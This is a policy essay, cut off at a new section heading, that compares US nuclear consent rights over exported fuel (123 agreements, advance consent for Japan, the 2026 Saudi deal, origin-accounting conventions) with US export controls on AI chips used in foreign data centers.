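# Origin-state consent rights over nuclear material as a model for exported AI chips

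## How nuclear exports and AI chip exports are controlled

Origin-state consent rights are legal powers that a country supplying nuclear material keeps over that material after the sale. A foreign utility that buys reactor fuel from the United States owns the fuel and uses it in its reactor, but its government has promised to get American approval before anyone extracts plutonium from the used fuel or transfers the fuel to a third party. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the material in the country where it is held.

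The US government also worries about what happens to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence once they have been exported. American law already restricts who may receive the most powerful ones, but once they are running in a foreign data center, the people using them may be anywhere with an internet connection. Could a state that supplies AI chips keep the kind of say over foreign data centers that the United States keeps over foreign reactor fuel? In this comparison, the origin state is the one that supplied the material or the chip, or that claims authority over it because of its technology. The host state is the one where the material or the data center is located.

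### From fresh fuel to plutonium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the variant that can sustain a chain reaction, and most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share, usually by spinning uranium gas through long rows of centrifuges. If the operators keep feeding the product back through the same centrifuges, it passes 20 percent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium, and eventually reaches the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer. Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to make bomb material.

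Suppose an American supplier ships uranium fuel enriched to 4 percent to a utility in Japan. The fuel cannot be made into a bomb as it is, but a country with centrifuges could enrich it to weapons grade with much less work than if it started with natural uranium. The supplier therefore cares about further enrichment even after the sale.

The utility loads the fuel and leaves it in the reactor for several years. The uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. By the time the operators remove the spent fuel, roughly 1 percent of it is plutonium. A large reactor discharges around 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 200 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for one weapon. Nobody exported this plutonium, which formed inside a Japanese reactor, but the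 United States claims a say over it because it came from American uranium.

Plutonium inside spent fuel is very hard to steal or use because the waste products around it are intensely radioactive. Reprocessing removes that obstacle by separating the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. Workers behind heavy shielding chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract both chemically. This has a civilian purpose, since both can go into new fuel, but it also yields plutonium that people can handle, move and, with the right skills, build into a weapon. The Arms Control Association notes in *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* that countries generally use enrichment and reprocessing for energy, but that the same technology can make weapons.

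In August 1978, the US Department of Energy told Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel assemblies to the United Kingdom for reprocessing, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). The United States approved the request, its first approval under procedures that Congress had enacted that March. The request involved both reprocessing and retransfer (passing an exported item on to a third party or country), either of which a supplier might want to refuse.

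### Two layers of nuclear control

US consent rights come from treaty-like agreements between governments. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids significant civilian nuclear trade with a country until the United States has concluded a cooperation agreement with it, known as a 123 agreement. Kerr and Nikitin list 26 of them, including one with Taiwan and one with the European Atomic Energy Community, which covers 27 states. The President submits each agreement to Congress, which has 90 days of continuous session to review it and can ordinarily block it only by enacting a resolution of disapproval. An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it. The exporter still needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which checks many of the same conditions again for the specific shipment.

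An agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must contain nine conditions. In plain words, and in the order in which they stand in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, they are:

1. The buyer keeps safeguards (accounting and inspection) on the material and equipment it receives, and on any plutonium or enriched uranium it produces with them, for as long as it has them. This duty outlives the agreement.
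2. The buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those with no American connection.
3. The buyer uses nothing it receives, and no plutonium or enriched uranium it produces with it, for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of the material and equipment, and of what the buyer produced with them, if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.
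5. The buyer does not pass items on to unauthorized persons, or out of its own jurisdiction, without American consent.
6. The buyer guards the material adequately against theft and sabotage.
7. The buyer does not enrich or reprocess the material without prior American approval. For plutonium, highly enriched uranium and anything that has been through a reactor, this extends to other changes in form or content.
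8. The buyer stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.
9. If the buyer receives sensitive nuclear technology (chiefly the know-how for enrichment and reprocessing), whatever nuclear material or plants it makes with that technology come under all the conditions above.

Most of these conditions are promises the buyer makes outright. The buyer has to ask first in only three areas: transferring items to others, enriching or reprocessing material, and storing the most dangerous material. In these areas the United States holds a consent right, meaning it can approve or refuse a specified later act, and it can exercise that right in several forms. The second and fourth conditions do not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

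The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but Congress must then approve the agreement before it takes effect. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force relied on such an exemption, although a 2006 statute separately exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements. The Arms Control Association points out that a standard agreement does not stop the buyer from getting enrichment technology from another country and using it on uranium that is also from another country.

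IAEA safeguards are the second layer of control. Under the standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the agency has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check whether any is missing. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider inspection powers.

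IAEA safeguards and supplier consent rights serve different purposes. The IAEA looks for diversion to weapons, but it does not enforce a buyer's promises to its supplier. If Japan reprocessed American-origin fuel without permission in a fully inspected plant, the IAEA could account for all the material and Japan would still have broken its agreement with the United States. American consent does not replace inspection either. The US-India agreement allows India to reprocess American-supplied fuel only if it first builds a new national facility for the purpose and operates it under IAEA safeguards.

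### From a chip design to a rented data center

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs its chips and sends the designs to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan. TSMC's factories print the circuits onto silicon wafers using machines from American, Dutch and Japanese firms. The finished processors go into packages with high-speed memory, much of it South Korean. Other companies mount the packages in servers, which then go to a data center in, say, Malaysia.

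The company that runs the Malaysian data center may have no interest in building AI models itself. It rents computing power to customers, called tenants, who pay by the hour or sign up for thousands of chips for years. A tenant in a third country can log in over the network, upload its data and code, train a model and download the result. This remote access gives the tenant full use of the chips without possessing them or moving them from the data center.

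A chip can make this whole journey without entering the United States and still be subject to American law under the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods that are the product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), counts more than a dozen versions of the rule, some tied to particular countries and others to particular companies or goods. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers it a major development that the US government kept this worldwide reach when it overhauled its chip rules in November 2026.

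### What a BIS license covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. A BIS license permits a transaction that those regulations would otherwise forbid. The applicant is normally a company, and the license can set conditions on what happens to the goods afterwards.

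Many goods are covered by the regulations but do not need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns against confusing being covered with needing a license. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The current rules for the most advanced chips are roughly as follows.

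Whether an AI chip export requires a US license depends first on its destination. The United States requires a license for exports to three groups of countries, which together include China, Russia and the Gulf states. Since November 2026 it has also required one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a license, provided the shipper reports the transaction.

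Whether a chip export needs a license also depends on the recipient. Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in May told exporters to keep applying for licenses when the chips are for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement therefore covers exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary even if the subsidiary is in a country that is not under an embargo.

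An item may also need a license because of how it will be used, wherever it goes. The newest of these end-use controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries.

An exporter's chance of getting a license depends partly on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes for each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular sale. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and some weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China and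 Macau. Approvals come with conditions. According to Morgan Lewis, buyers must screen their own customers, partly to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

Three acts can require a license under the regulations, and the differences between them matter greatly for the comparison with nuclear fuel.

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. If a factory in Texas assembles a server and sends it to Malaysia, that is an export.
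- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia fits this definition, even though for the buyer it is simply the first delivery. If the Malaysian company later moves the servers to Thailand, that is another reexport.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or the end user of an item within the same foreign country. The Malaysian company might sell its servers to a neighbor, or keep them and put them to a different use.

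The nuclear rule on retransfer covers much of the same conduct, since a buyer needs consent both to give material to unauthorized persons and to send it out of its jurisdiction. In-country transfer is broader in one respect, because a new end use is enough to count as a transfer even if the owner and location stay the same. The wording of the definitions does not settle whether a new tenant logging in from abroad amounts to any of these three acts.

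Nuclear and chip export controls also differ in who takes on obligations. Every license to export nuclear fuel requires a 123 agreement, in which a foreign government accepts obligations of its own. The export regulations don't require a similar agreement for a chip license. The license's conditions apply to the companies involved, and the host state may not have signed anything.

### The argument in six premises

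The case for extending nuclear-style consent rights to AI chips can be set out in six premises. If all of them hold, states that supply chips could have rights over foreign data centers comparable to those the United States has over fuel in foreign reactors.

1. A seller state can keep a say after the sale. The buyer owns the goods, and the seller's government nonetheless has a legal right to approve or refuse certain things the buyer may later want to do with them.

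2. The say can attach to an identifiable thing. In the nuclear trade it attaches to the uranium and then to the plutonium that comes from it. With chips it might be the hardware, the computing power, or the models that tenants train.

3. There is a definite act to consent to. Reprocessing is an example: a plant either dissolves the fuel or leaves it whole. The candidates in a data center are letting in a new tenant and starting to train a model.

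4. Someone can see the act in time. When American officials consider reprocessing at a newer plant, the Atomic Energy Act tells them to give the greatest weight to whether the United States would have warning of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. A right over chips would need its own version of that warning.

5. Host states would accept the terms. A government that signs a 123 agreement lets another country veto some of what happens on its own territory, and it does so because it wants what the supplier is selling. Chip buyers would have to want the chips that much.

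6. The origin state can make a breach costly. For nuclear material the law provides for cutting off further exports and, in the gravest cases, for demanding the return of what the United States has already supplied. A chip supplier would need penalties that still hurt when the servers are already in the buyer's building.

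## What a consent right is and the forms it takes

A consent right is a power the origin state keeps after an export to approve or refuse a specified act involving the exported item or something the buyer has made from it. The buyer has to wait for an answer, so if the United States never replies to a request to reprocess spent fuel, the fuel stays in storage.

Agreements and licenses contain several other terms that resemble consent rights. One is a ban, under which no one can approve the buyer's request, and the two governments would have to change their agreement to make the act lawful. Congress avoided a ban on reprocessing. In Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2160*, it disclaimed any intention to prohibit the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel "permanently or unconditionally."

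A promise of peaceful use lets the buyer judge whether a use is peaceful. Under a consent right, South Korea would be in breach if it reprocessed American fuel without US approval, even for entirely civilian purposes that kept its promise. A duty to notify is weaker than a consent right because the buyer only has to report what it is doing and can then carry on. Chip shippers do much the same when they report deliveries to American-headquartered companies in Malaysia or Brazil.

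Officials decide whether to grant an export license before the goods leave, based on what they know at the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a shipment of fresh fuel once. By the time anyone wants to reprocess the fuel, it has spent several years in a reactor and perhaps decades in storage, and the buyer's country may have a very different government.

Congress wrote the two main consent rights into Section 123a of the Act. Under paragraph 5, the buyer guarantees that it will not transfer items to unauthorized persons or out of its jurisdiction "without the consent of the United States." Under paragraph 7, it guarantees not to enrich or reprocess "without the prior approval of the United States." Most of the argument about consent rights arises because neither paragraph specifies how far in advance approval may be given or how many activities one approval may cover. On a generous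 reading, American officials could approve the reprocessing of one batch of fuel next month, or of all the fuel a country will reprocess in the next thirty years.

### One request under Section 131

Suppose a government with no standing permission wants to send American-origin spent fuel to France for reprocessing. If the United States agrees, its approval is legally a "subsequent arrangement", meaning an arrangement between governments made under an existing 123 agreement. The term also covers arrangements on matters such as spent fuel storage and physical security, but not purely private deals.

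The Secretary of Energy can grant approval only if the Secretary of State concurs. Energy must also consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they can only object, not stop the approval.

Any of the four can delay the arrangement, though, if it thinks the arrangement might significantly contribute to proliferation. The State Department then has sixty days to write an unclassified assessment of whether the safeguards and the peaceful-use promises are good enough. Energy cannot go ahead during that time unless the President waives the requirement and explains the waiver to Congress.

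The Energy Department must then determine in writing that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security" and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The approval takes effect no sooner than fifteen days after the notice is published. If the State Department uses its full sixty days, the two periods total 75 days.

Because this request involves reprocessing, Energy also has to send its reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers of Congress and wait fifteen days of continuous session, not counting longer recesses. In an emergency, the President can shorten the wait to fifteen calendar days. Congress gets no special vote, but members who object can lobby the administration or try to pass an ordinary law.

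The same report and waiting period apply again if the fuel's owner later wants to bring home more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium. Five hundred grams is about a sixteenth of the amount the IAEA assumes could be enough for one weapon.

The test officials apply depends on the reprocessing plant's history. If, before March 10, 1978, the plant had never handled power-reactor fuel and the United States had not approved it to do so, the Secretaries of Energy and State must judge that approval will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Their main consideration is whether the United States would get timely warning of a diversion. For other plants, the Secretary of Energy only has to try to secure comparable conditions.

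All these waiting periods are minimums. The law provides for "timely consideration" and required the agencies to set deadlines for collecting each other's views, but a request is not automatically approved if the agencies fail to answer it, so a utility whose storage pools are filling up cannot know when it will get a decision.

Before 1978, governments applied for consent on a form called the MB-10, and American officials granted requests "almost as a matter of course," according to Greenberg (2019) in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*. Congress then kept the batch-by-batch requests but added interagency review, notice and waiting periods.

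### Renunciation and case-by-case approval

At the strictest end of the scale, the buyer gives up the activity altogether, which is a ban under the definition above. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, whoever supplied the material. Nonproliferation specialists call this the gold standard. According to an Arms Control Association analysis (2026), members of Congress often use the phrase to mean that the buyer must also accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

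If the Emirates wanted a centrifuge plant, they could not file a request under Section 131 and would have to renegotiate their agreement. They secured an opening to do so, because the United States agreed that their terms would be no less favorable than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The Emirates have the strictest terms on reprocessing at home, but the United States gave them advance permission to send spent fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing.

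The next form is case-by-case approval, which the Section 131 procedure fits most naturally. The Carter administration used it after 1978 and told Congress that it would judge each request against the criteria in the law. The United States can change its decision from one shipment to the next, which is useful for the supplier but frustrates anyone trying to finance a plant.

A case-by-case right can also be weak. The first US agreement with China, signed in 1985 and replaced in 2015, gave no permission to reprocess American-supplied fuel. If China wanted to do so, the two governments would consult, consider the plan favorably and try to agree on long-term terms within six months. China would not reprocess the fuel during that time. If they failed to agree, they would discuss how China might go ahead on an interim basis.

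The agreement's wording leaves unclear whether China had to wait for U.S. consent. Congress let the agreement proceed but made export licenses depend on a presidential certification about China's nonproliferation conduct, which no President gave until 1998.

### Approval through a joint commission

South Korea spent years asking for terms like Japan's, which allow both enrichment and reprocessing. The United States refused, and the two countries compromised in their 2015 agreement. It created a joint high-level commission to discuss enrichment and other matters. South Korea may enrich American-supplied uranium to less than 20 percent if both governments agree through the commission.

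The same agreement is looser about laboratory work, giving South Korean scientists standing permission to carry out the early steps of an experimental method of recycling spent fuel at certain facilities. Negotiators choose a form of consent for each kind of act, so placing a whole country at one point on the scale is a bit misleading.

For ten years the commission route produced no enrichment program, because the United States opposed one. In November 2025, President Trump reversed that position. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean program, which the Arms Control Association expects to go ahead without a transfer of American enrichment technology.

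American policy had changed in the meantime while the agreement stayed the same, and that change probably would have had the same effect under plain case-by-case approval. The commission lets South Korea raise the question at a senior level, which has some value, but the United States can take part in it for a decade and keep refusing.

### Japan and the Tokai plant

Advance consent is approval given beforehand for a whole program of activities, so the buyer does not have to ask each time. Japan got it in 1988, after a dispute that began in 1977.

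In 1977 a Japanese state corporation was about to start up the country's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo. The French-designed plant could handle about 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Most of the fuel in Japan's reactors came from the United States. Under the two countries' 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess that fuel at home only after both governments had jointly determined that safeguards would work at the plant, which was on its face a technical question.

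Jimmy Carter had taken office that January wanting to stop the spread of separated plutonium. Three years earlier, India had exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In April 1977, Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, and his officials held back the joint determination on Tokai. They wanted Japan to consider ways of running the plant that would never produce pure plutonium. The Japanese government answered that Japan had few energy resources and had already built the plant. It also objected that Britain and France were reprocessing without this obstacle.

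The two governments settled in September 1977. For two years, Tokai could run as designed and process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel, roughly what five large reactors discharge in a year. In exchange, Japan put off building a plant to convert the plutonium for use in new fuel and put off using plutonium commercially in ordinary reactors. It also agreed to experiment with coprocessing, which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium throughout.

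As a physical limit, 99 tonnes was not very strict. Spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so that much contains close to a tonne, enough for more than a hundred weapons on the IAEA's assumption about how much each one needs. The United States mostly gained time, along with promises about what Japan would do with the plutonium afterwards. That was a lot to gain from a right that, in the 1968 text, concerned only whether safeguards would work. Some of the gains lasted. When Japan eventually built its conversion plant, it chose a process that mixes the plutonium with uranium before turning it into powder.

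The United States extended the permission several times, and from late 1981 it let Tokai run at full capacity. Each extension had an end date, so Japan had to keep asking for another. A utility can manage that way with one pilot plant, but Japan was planning a much larger commercial plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of the main island, and wanted to know before construction began whether it would be allowed to operate the plant.

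In July 1981, President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would "not inhibit or set back civil reprocessing" in countries with advanced nuclear programs where he saw no proliferation risk. A year later, the State Department said it would grant approvals that lasted for the life of carefully defined programs.

Sweden and Norway were the first to benefit, in 1984. Their agreements allowed them to send American-origin spent fuel to two named plants, Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France, for thirty years. The agreements did not let them bring the separated plutonium home, and Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, so it was hard to argue that the arrangement gave anyone a new route to a bomb. Opponents sued anyway, and a federal court dismissed the case in 1985 as a political question that judges should not decide.

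The agreement with Japan went much further. Its main text contains the consent rights that Section 123 requires. In an implementing agreement, the United States gave its consent for the main agreement's full term, initially thirty years. Japan could reprocess spent fuel at home, ship it to Europe and use the resulting plutonium. The consent also covered plants that had not been built yet.

The United States can suspend the consent, but the two governments agreed that such a decision would "only be taken in the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern." The decision would have to be made at the highest levels of government, and the suspension could be no broader or longer than necessary.

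Reagan sent the agreement to Congress in November 1987. The Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had opposed it, and the General Accounting Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the consent did not meet the law's requirement of timely warning. The Senate still rejected a resolution of disapproval in March 1988, by 53 votes to 30, and the agreement took effect that July.

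India's terms are a little closer to the middle of the scale. The 2008 agreement grants consent to reprocess in principle, but India could not use it until it had agreed detailed procedures with the United States, which the two governments signed in July 2010. The procedures cover reprocessing at two new plants, and the United States can suspend the permission on limited grounds after consulting India. India therefore has standing consent, but only for plants it has yet to build to agreed terms, whereas Japan's existing plants could continue reprocessing immediately.

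### Does advance consent give the right away?

Greenberg, a lawyer, argues that it does, and that the policy is hard to reconcile with the law. He questions how an agreement that permits all reprocessing for thirty years differs from one with no consent requirement. He reads "prior approval" as a decision officials make later, once the buyer has a specific plan for a specific batch of fuel. On this reading, Section 123 requires the President to secure the right, and Section 131 governs how the Secretary of Energy uses it each time.

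Greenberg's best evidence is the wording of the risk test for newer plants. Officials must find that reprocessing will not make proliferation significantly more likely than it is when the buyer asks for approval. They can make that comparison for fuel that a plant will process this year, but he considers it impossible for fuel it will process in thirty years, when the technology and the buyer's politics may both have changed. The General Accounting Office made much the same point about Japan in 1988.

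I think the text is a little less one-sided than that. Section 131 also requires officials to speed up their review when an agreement already sets out the conditions for reprocessing, so Congress clearly expected some of the questions to be settled in advance. Greenberg answers that an agreement may set out the conditions for approval without containing the approval itself. That distinction is fair but narrow. If the United States has promised to approve whenever a buyer meets every condition, and the buyer meets them, the later approval is mostly a formality.

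In practice the legal question is settled. The courts declined to hear it, Congress has repeatedly let such agreements take effect, and Greenberg himself expects that any administration could defend the policy successfully. The 1996 agreement with Euratom went further than Japan's, allowing reprocessing at any facility Euratom chose to designate, which makes advance consent hard to distinguish from a duty to notify.

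The case for advance consent is that reliable partners need predictability. A commercial reprocessing plant costs billions of dollars and takes many years to build, and no sensible buyer would start one if a foreign government could shut it down by not answering a request for consent. A buyer facing that risk also has a reason to get its next reactor or fuel contract from another country, and the United States has no say over material that it had no part in supplying or producing. In return for advance consent, the Reagan administration also got a new agreement with Japan that included several conditions Congress had made compulsory in 1978, which the 1968 agreement lacked.

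How much the United States gave up depends on whether it could ever use the suspension clause. Suspending an ally's consent takes a decision at the highest level of government in an extreme case, which is much harder than delaying a reply to a request. Japan has built up more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and the United States has never suspended its consent. That could mean the consent was well placed, since Japan has kept its material under safeguards and built no weapons. It also means that American influence over the stockpile has consisted mainly of diplomatic pressure. Since the agreement's initial thirty-year term ended in 2018, either government can end it on six months' notice, which gives the United States a somewhat more usable threat.

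### The Saudi enrichment clauses

The newest variation is the agreement the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026. Earlier talks had stalled for years because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing, as the Emirates had. The agreement leaves the question of enrichment open and sets out steps toward deciding it.

Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion, the chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment. After that, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium received under the agreement, or produced with equipment it received, "if the parties agree in writing." The Arms Control Association reads the text as limiting any plant that uses American technology to 5 percent uranium-235, about what ordinary reactor fuel needs. Enriching up to 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons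 grade, would first require the two governments to complete a second study on that level.

The United States has therefore kept its right to refuse, and could decline to sign if it disliked the study's result. This is formally similar to South Korea's position, with a timetable added. The larger difference is in what the United States might provide if it agreed. It has never given enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, and the Saudi agreement provides for talks on doing so. Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never had access to the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would keep the know-how secret permanently, and points out that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down.

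A refusal might not be permanent either. According to the Arms Control Association, the Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment on its own or with another supplier after ten years. This term may be in two side letters on how the agreement will work, which remain classified. If the report is right, the American right to refuse would still cover American-supplied uranium but would do little to stop Saudi Arabia from enriching.

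Other governments will read these clauses closely. The Emirates can cite them to ask for better terms under the promise they obtained in 2009. The Associated Press report *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (WGAU, 2026) describes the agreement as a potential model for other nuclear deals the administration is pursuing.

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on August 24. Because it includes no exemption from the nine conditions, it needed 90 days of review but no vote of approval. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced a resolution of disapproval in October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Much of the opposition was about inspections, since Saudi Arabia did not have to accept the Additional Protocol and signed a narrower bilateral safeguards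 agreement instead. Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, defended the deal as safe and transparent, though a year earlier he had wanted any Saudi agreement to meet the gold standard.

Democrats forced a Senate vote, due on December 8, 2026, on whether to take up the resolution. Taking it up needed only a simple majority, but blocking the agreement would also require the Republican-controlled House to pass the resolution, and then enough votes to override a near-certain veto. The agreement was due to take effect on December 14, once the two governments had exchanged diplomatic notes confirming that they had met their requirements.

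Even that date was uncertain. Trump had insisted since July that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, although the text contains no such condition. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) adds that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that the next Congress could make implementation difficult. It could, for instance, attach conditions to nuclear exports, as an earlier Congress did with China.

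### What a chip license can already imitate

Case-by-case approval already exists for chips, at least for the hardware. A Malaysian company that wants to move servers full of advanced chips to Thailand, where American rules require a license, must first get approval from BIS, even if it bought the servers years ago. This requirement fits the definition of a consent right. BIS can also require a license for a new end user or end use inside Malaysia. BIS does not have to publish a notice of each approval or report it to Congress and wait, as the Secretary of Energy must for reprocessing.

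The limited permission for Tokai is probably the nuclear consent that most resembles an ordinary chip license. It set a quantity and an end date, along with side conditions on what the buyer would do next. A BIS license normally does the same, with a four-year term. If the United States wanted the operator of a foreign data center to keep returning for approval, it could issue short licenses for small batches of chips and review the operator's conduct before each new one. This would work as long as the operator still wanted more chips.

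BIS can imitate advance consent too. In 2024 it opened a program to approve particular data centers in advance, so that suppliers can ship to them without a separate license each time. The Swedish and Norwegian agreements similarly named the plants. But buyers get much less security from BIS, which can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, while Japan has a written promise that the United States will suspend its consent only in an extreme case. A data center operator that has borrowed heavily to buy chips might well want such a promise, but under the present rules it has no government agreement to rely on.

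Renunciation is harder to copy with an export license, because the license binds one company, while the Emirates gave up enrichment for the whole country, whatever the uranium's origin. A license can forbid a buyer in Malaysia ever to serve certain customers, and BIS could refuse every request to relax the condition, but another company there could serve the same customers with Chinese chips.

The South Korean form has no counterpart in a license, because a joint commission needs a second government that has accepted obligations and wants to discuss them. To set one up, the United States would have to negotiate a separate agreement with the host state.

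## What the right attaches to: origin, products and overlapping claims

A right to approve reprocessing is little use unless both governments agree on which fuel it covers. A fuel rod in a Japanese storage pool has no physical property that marks it as American, and one plant may hold uranium from several countries. Governments therefore use bookkeeping to label quantities of material as obligated, meaning that a supplier's conditions apply to that quantity wherever it goes. Plant operators then apply the same label to whatever the material becomes.

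### From fuel to product

American obligations cover plutonium made with US-supplied equipment as well as plutonium made from US-supplied fuel. If a country buys an American reactor and runs it on uranium from Kazakhstan, the plutonium in the spent fuel is still US-obligated.

The claim can also arise from the fuel alone. A Federal Register notice (2025) describes 186 spent fuel assemblies going from OPAL, a research reactor in Sydney designed by an Argentine company, to the La Hague reprocessing plant in France. The assemblies held about 425 kilograms of US-obligated uranium and 4 kilograms of plutonium, which the notice also lists as US-obligated although it formed in Australia.

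### Equivalence and proportionality

*Uranium Exports and Production*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes a typical route in which a Japanese utility buys Australian uranium, then has it converted in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain. Conversion and enrichment plants mix uranium from many mines, and after that nobody can separate it by origin.

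The industry handles this with two conventions. Under the principle of equivalence, when obligated material can no longer be distinguished from the rest of a mixture, the operator designates an equal quantity of the mixture as obligated. The replacement can't be of lower quality, so natural uranium can't replace enriched uranium. Under the principle of proportionality, when obligated material is mixed with other material and then processed or irradiated, the supplier's share of the output equals its share of the input.

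Britain's energy ministry, DESNZ, tells operators in *Importing / exporting nuclear-related items* to measure a share by the mass of uranium-235 for enriched uranium, and by the mass of the whole element for natural uranium and plutonium.

If a fuel plant blends 10 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium, enriched to 4 percent, with 10 tonnes of other uranium, enriched to 3 percent, the Australian uranium contributes 400 kilograms of uranium-235 and the other uranium contributes 300. The blend is 20 tonnes at 3.5 percent, with 700 kilograms of uranium-235.

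Australia's share of the uranium-235 is 400/700, or about 57 percent, so its label covers 11.4 tonnes of the blend. If the plant had split the blend by total weight instead, the label would have covered 10 tonnes at 3.5 percent. That amount contains only 350 kilograms of uranium-235, so Australia's conditions would no longer have applied to the other 50 kilograms.

A utility then burns the fuel. The 20 tonnes of spent fuel are roughly 1 percent plutonium, or about 200 kilograms, and 57 percent of that, about 114 kilograms, is Australian-obligated. This is enough for 14 weapons at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. The utility needs Australian consent to reprocess the Australian share, although no one can identify which rods contain it.

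### Australia's accounts

Australia is a good test of this system because it has about a third of the world's uranium and no power reactors, so it exports nearly everything it mines. Its 25 agreements cover 43 countries and Taiwan. Buyers need Australia's consent to retransfer the material, reprocess it, or enrich it to 20 percent or more. They can enrich it for ordinary reactor fuel without consent, which is looser than the American condition on enrichment. Australia has given Japan and Euratom advance consent to reprocess.

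The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) records the weight of each outgoing shipment, and the receiving country's authorities confirm that it arrived. Each year those authorities report what they hold. ASNO compares the reports with shipping documents and its own calculations of how much uranium the reactors should have consumed and plutonium they should have produced. The table compares ASNO's figures for 2023 with those for 2000 from DFAT's *Annex C AONM Overseas*.

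| Australian-obligated material abroad (tonnes) | End of 2000 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 47,787 | 150,546 |
| Natural uranium | 19,045 | 38,483 |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 19,590 | 27,932 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 7,073 | 21,547 |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 56.4 | 232 |
| Separated plutonium | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Thorium | 86 | none listed |
| Total | 93,638 | 238,741 |

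ASNO listed 11.1 tonnes of separated plutonium for 2023, which is almost certainly a misprint for 1.1. The column adds up to the printed total only with 1.1, and ASNO's *Output 1.3* listed 1.5 tonnes for 2020.

These accounts depend heavily on the partners' honesty. The IAEA inspects the same material, but its inspectors generally disregard which supplier's label it carries. ASNO's calculations would probably expose a large discrepancy but are less likely to expose a small one.

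ASNO also sends suppliers an annual account of their material in Australia. The United States, in turn, is a host state for Australian uranium. A US regulation, set out in NRC's *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*, forbids holders to use that uranium for naval propulsion or depleted uranium munitions, among other military purposes.

### Swapping labels and sharing them

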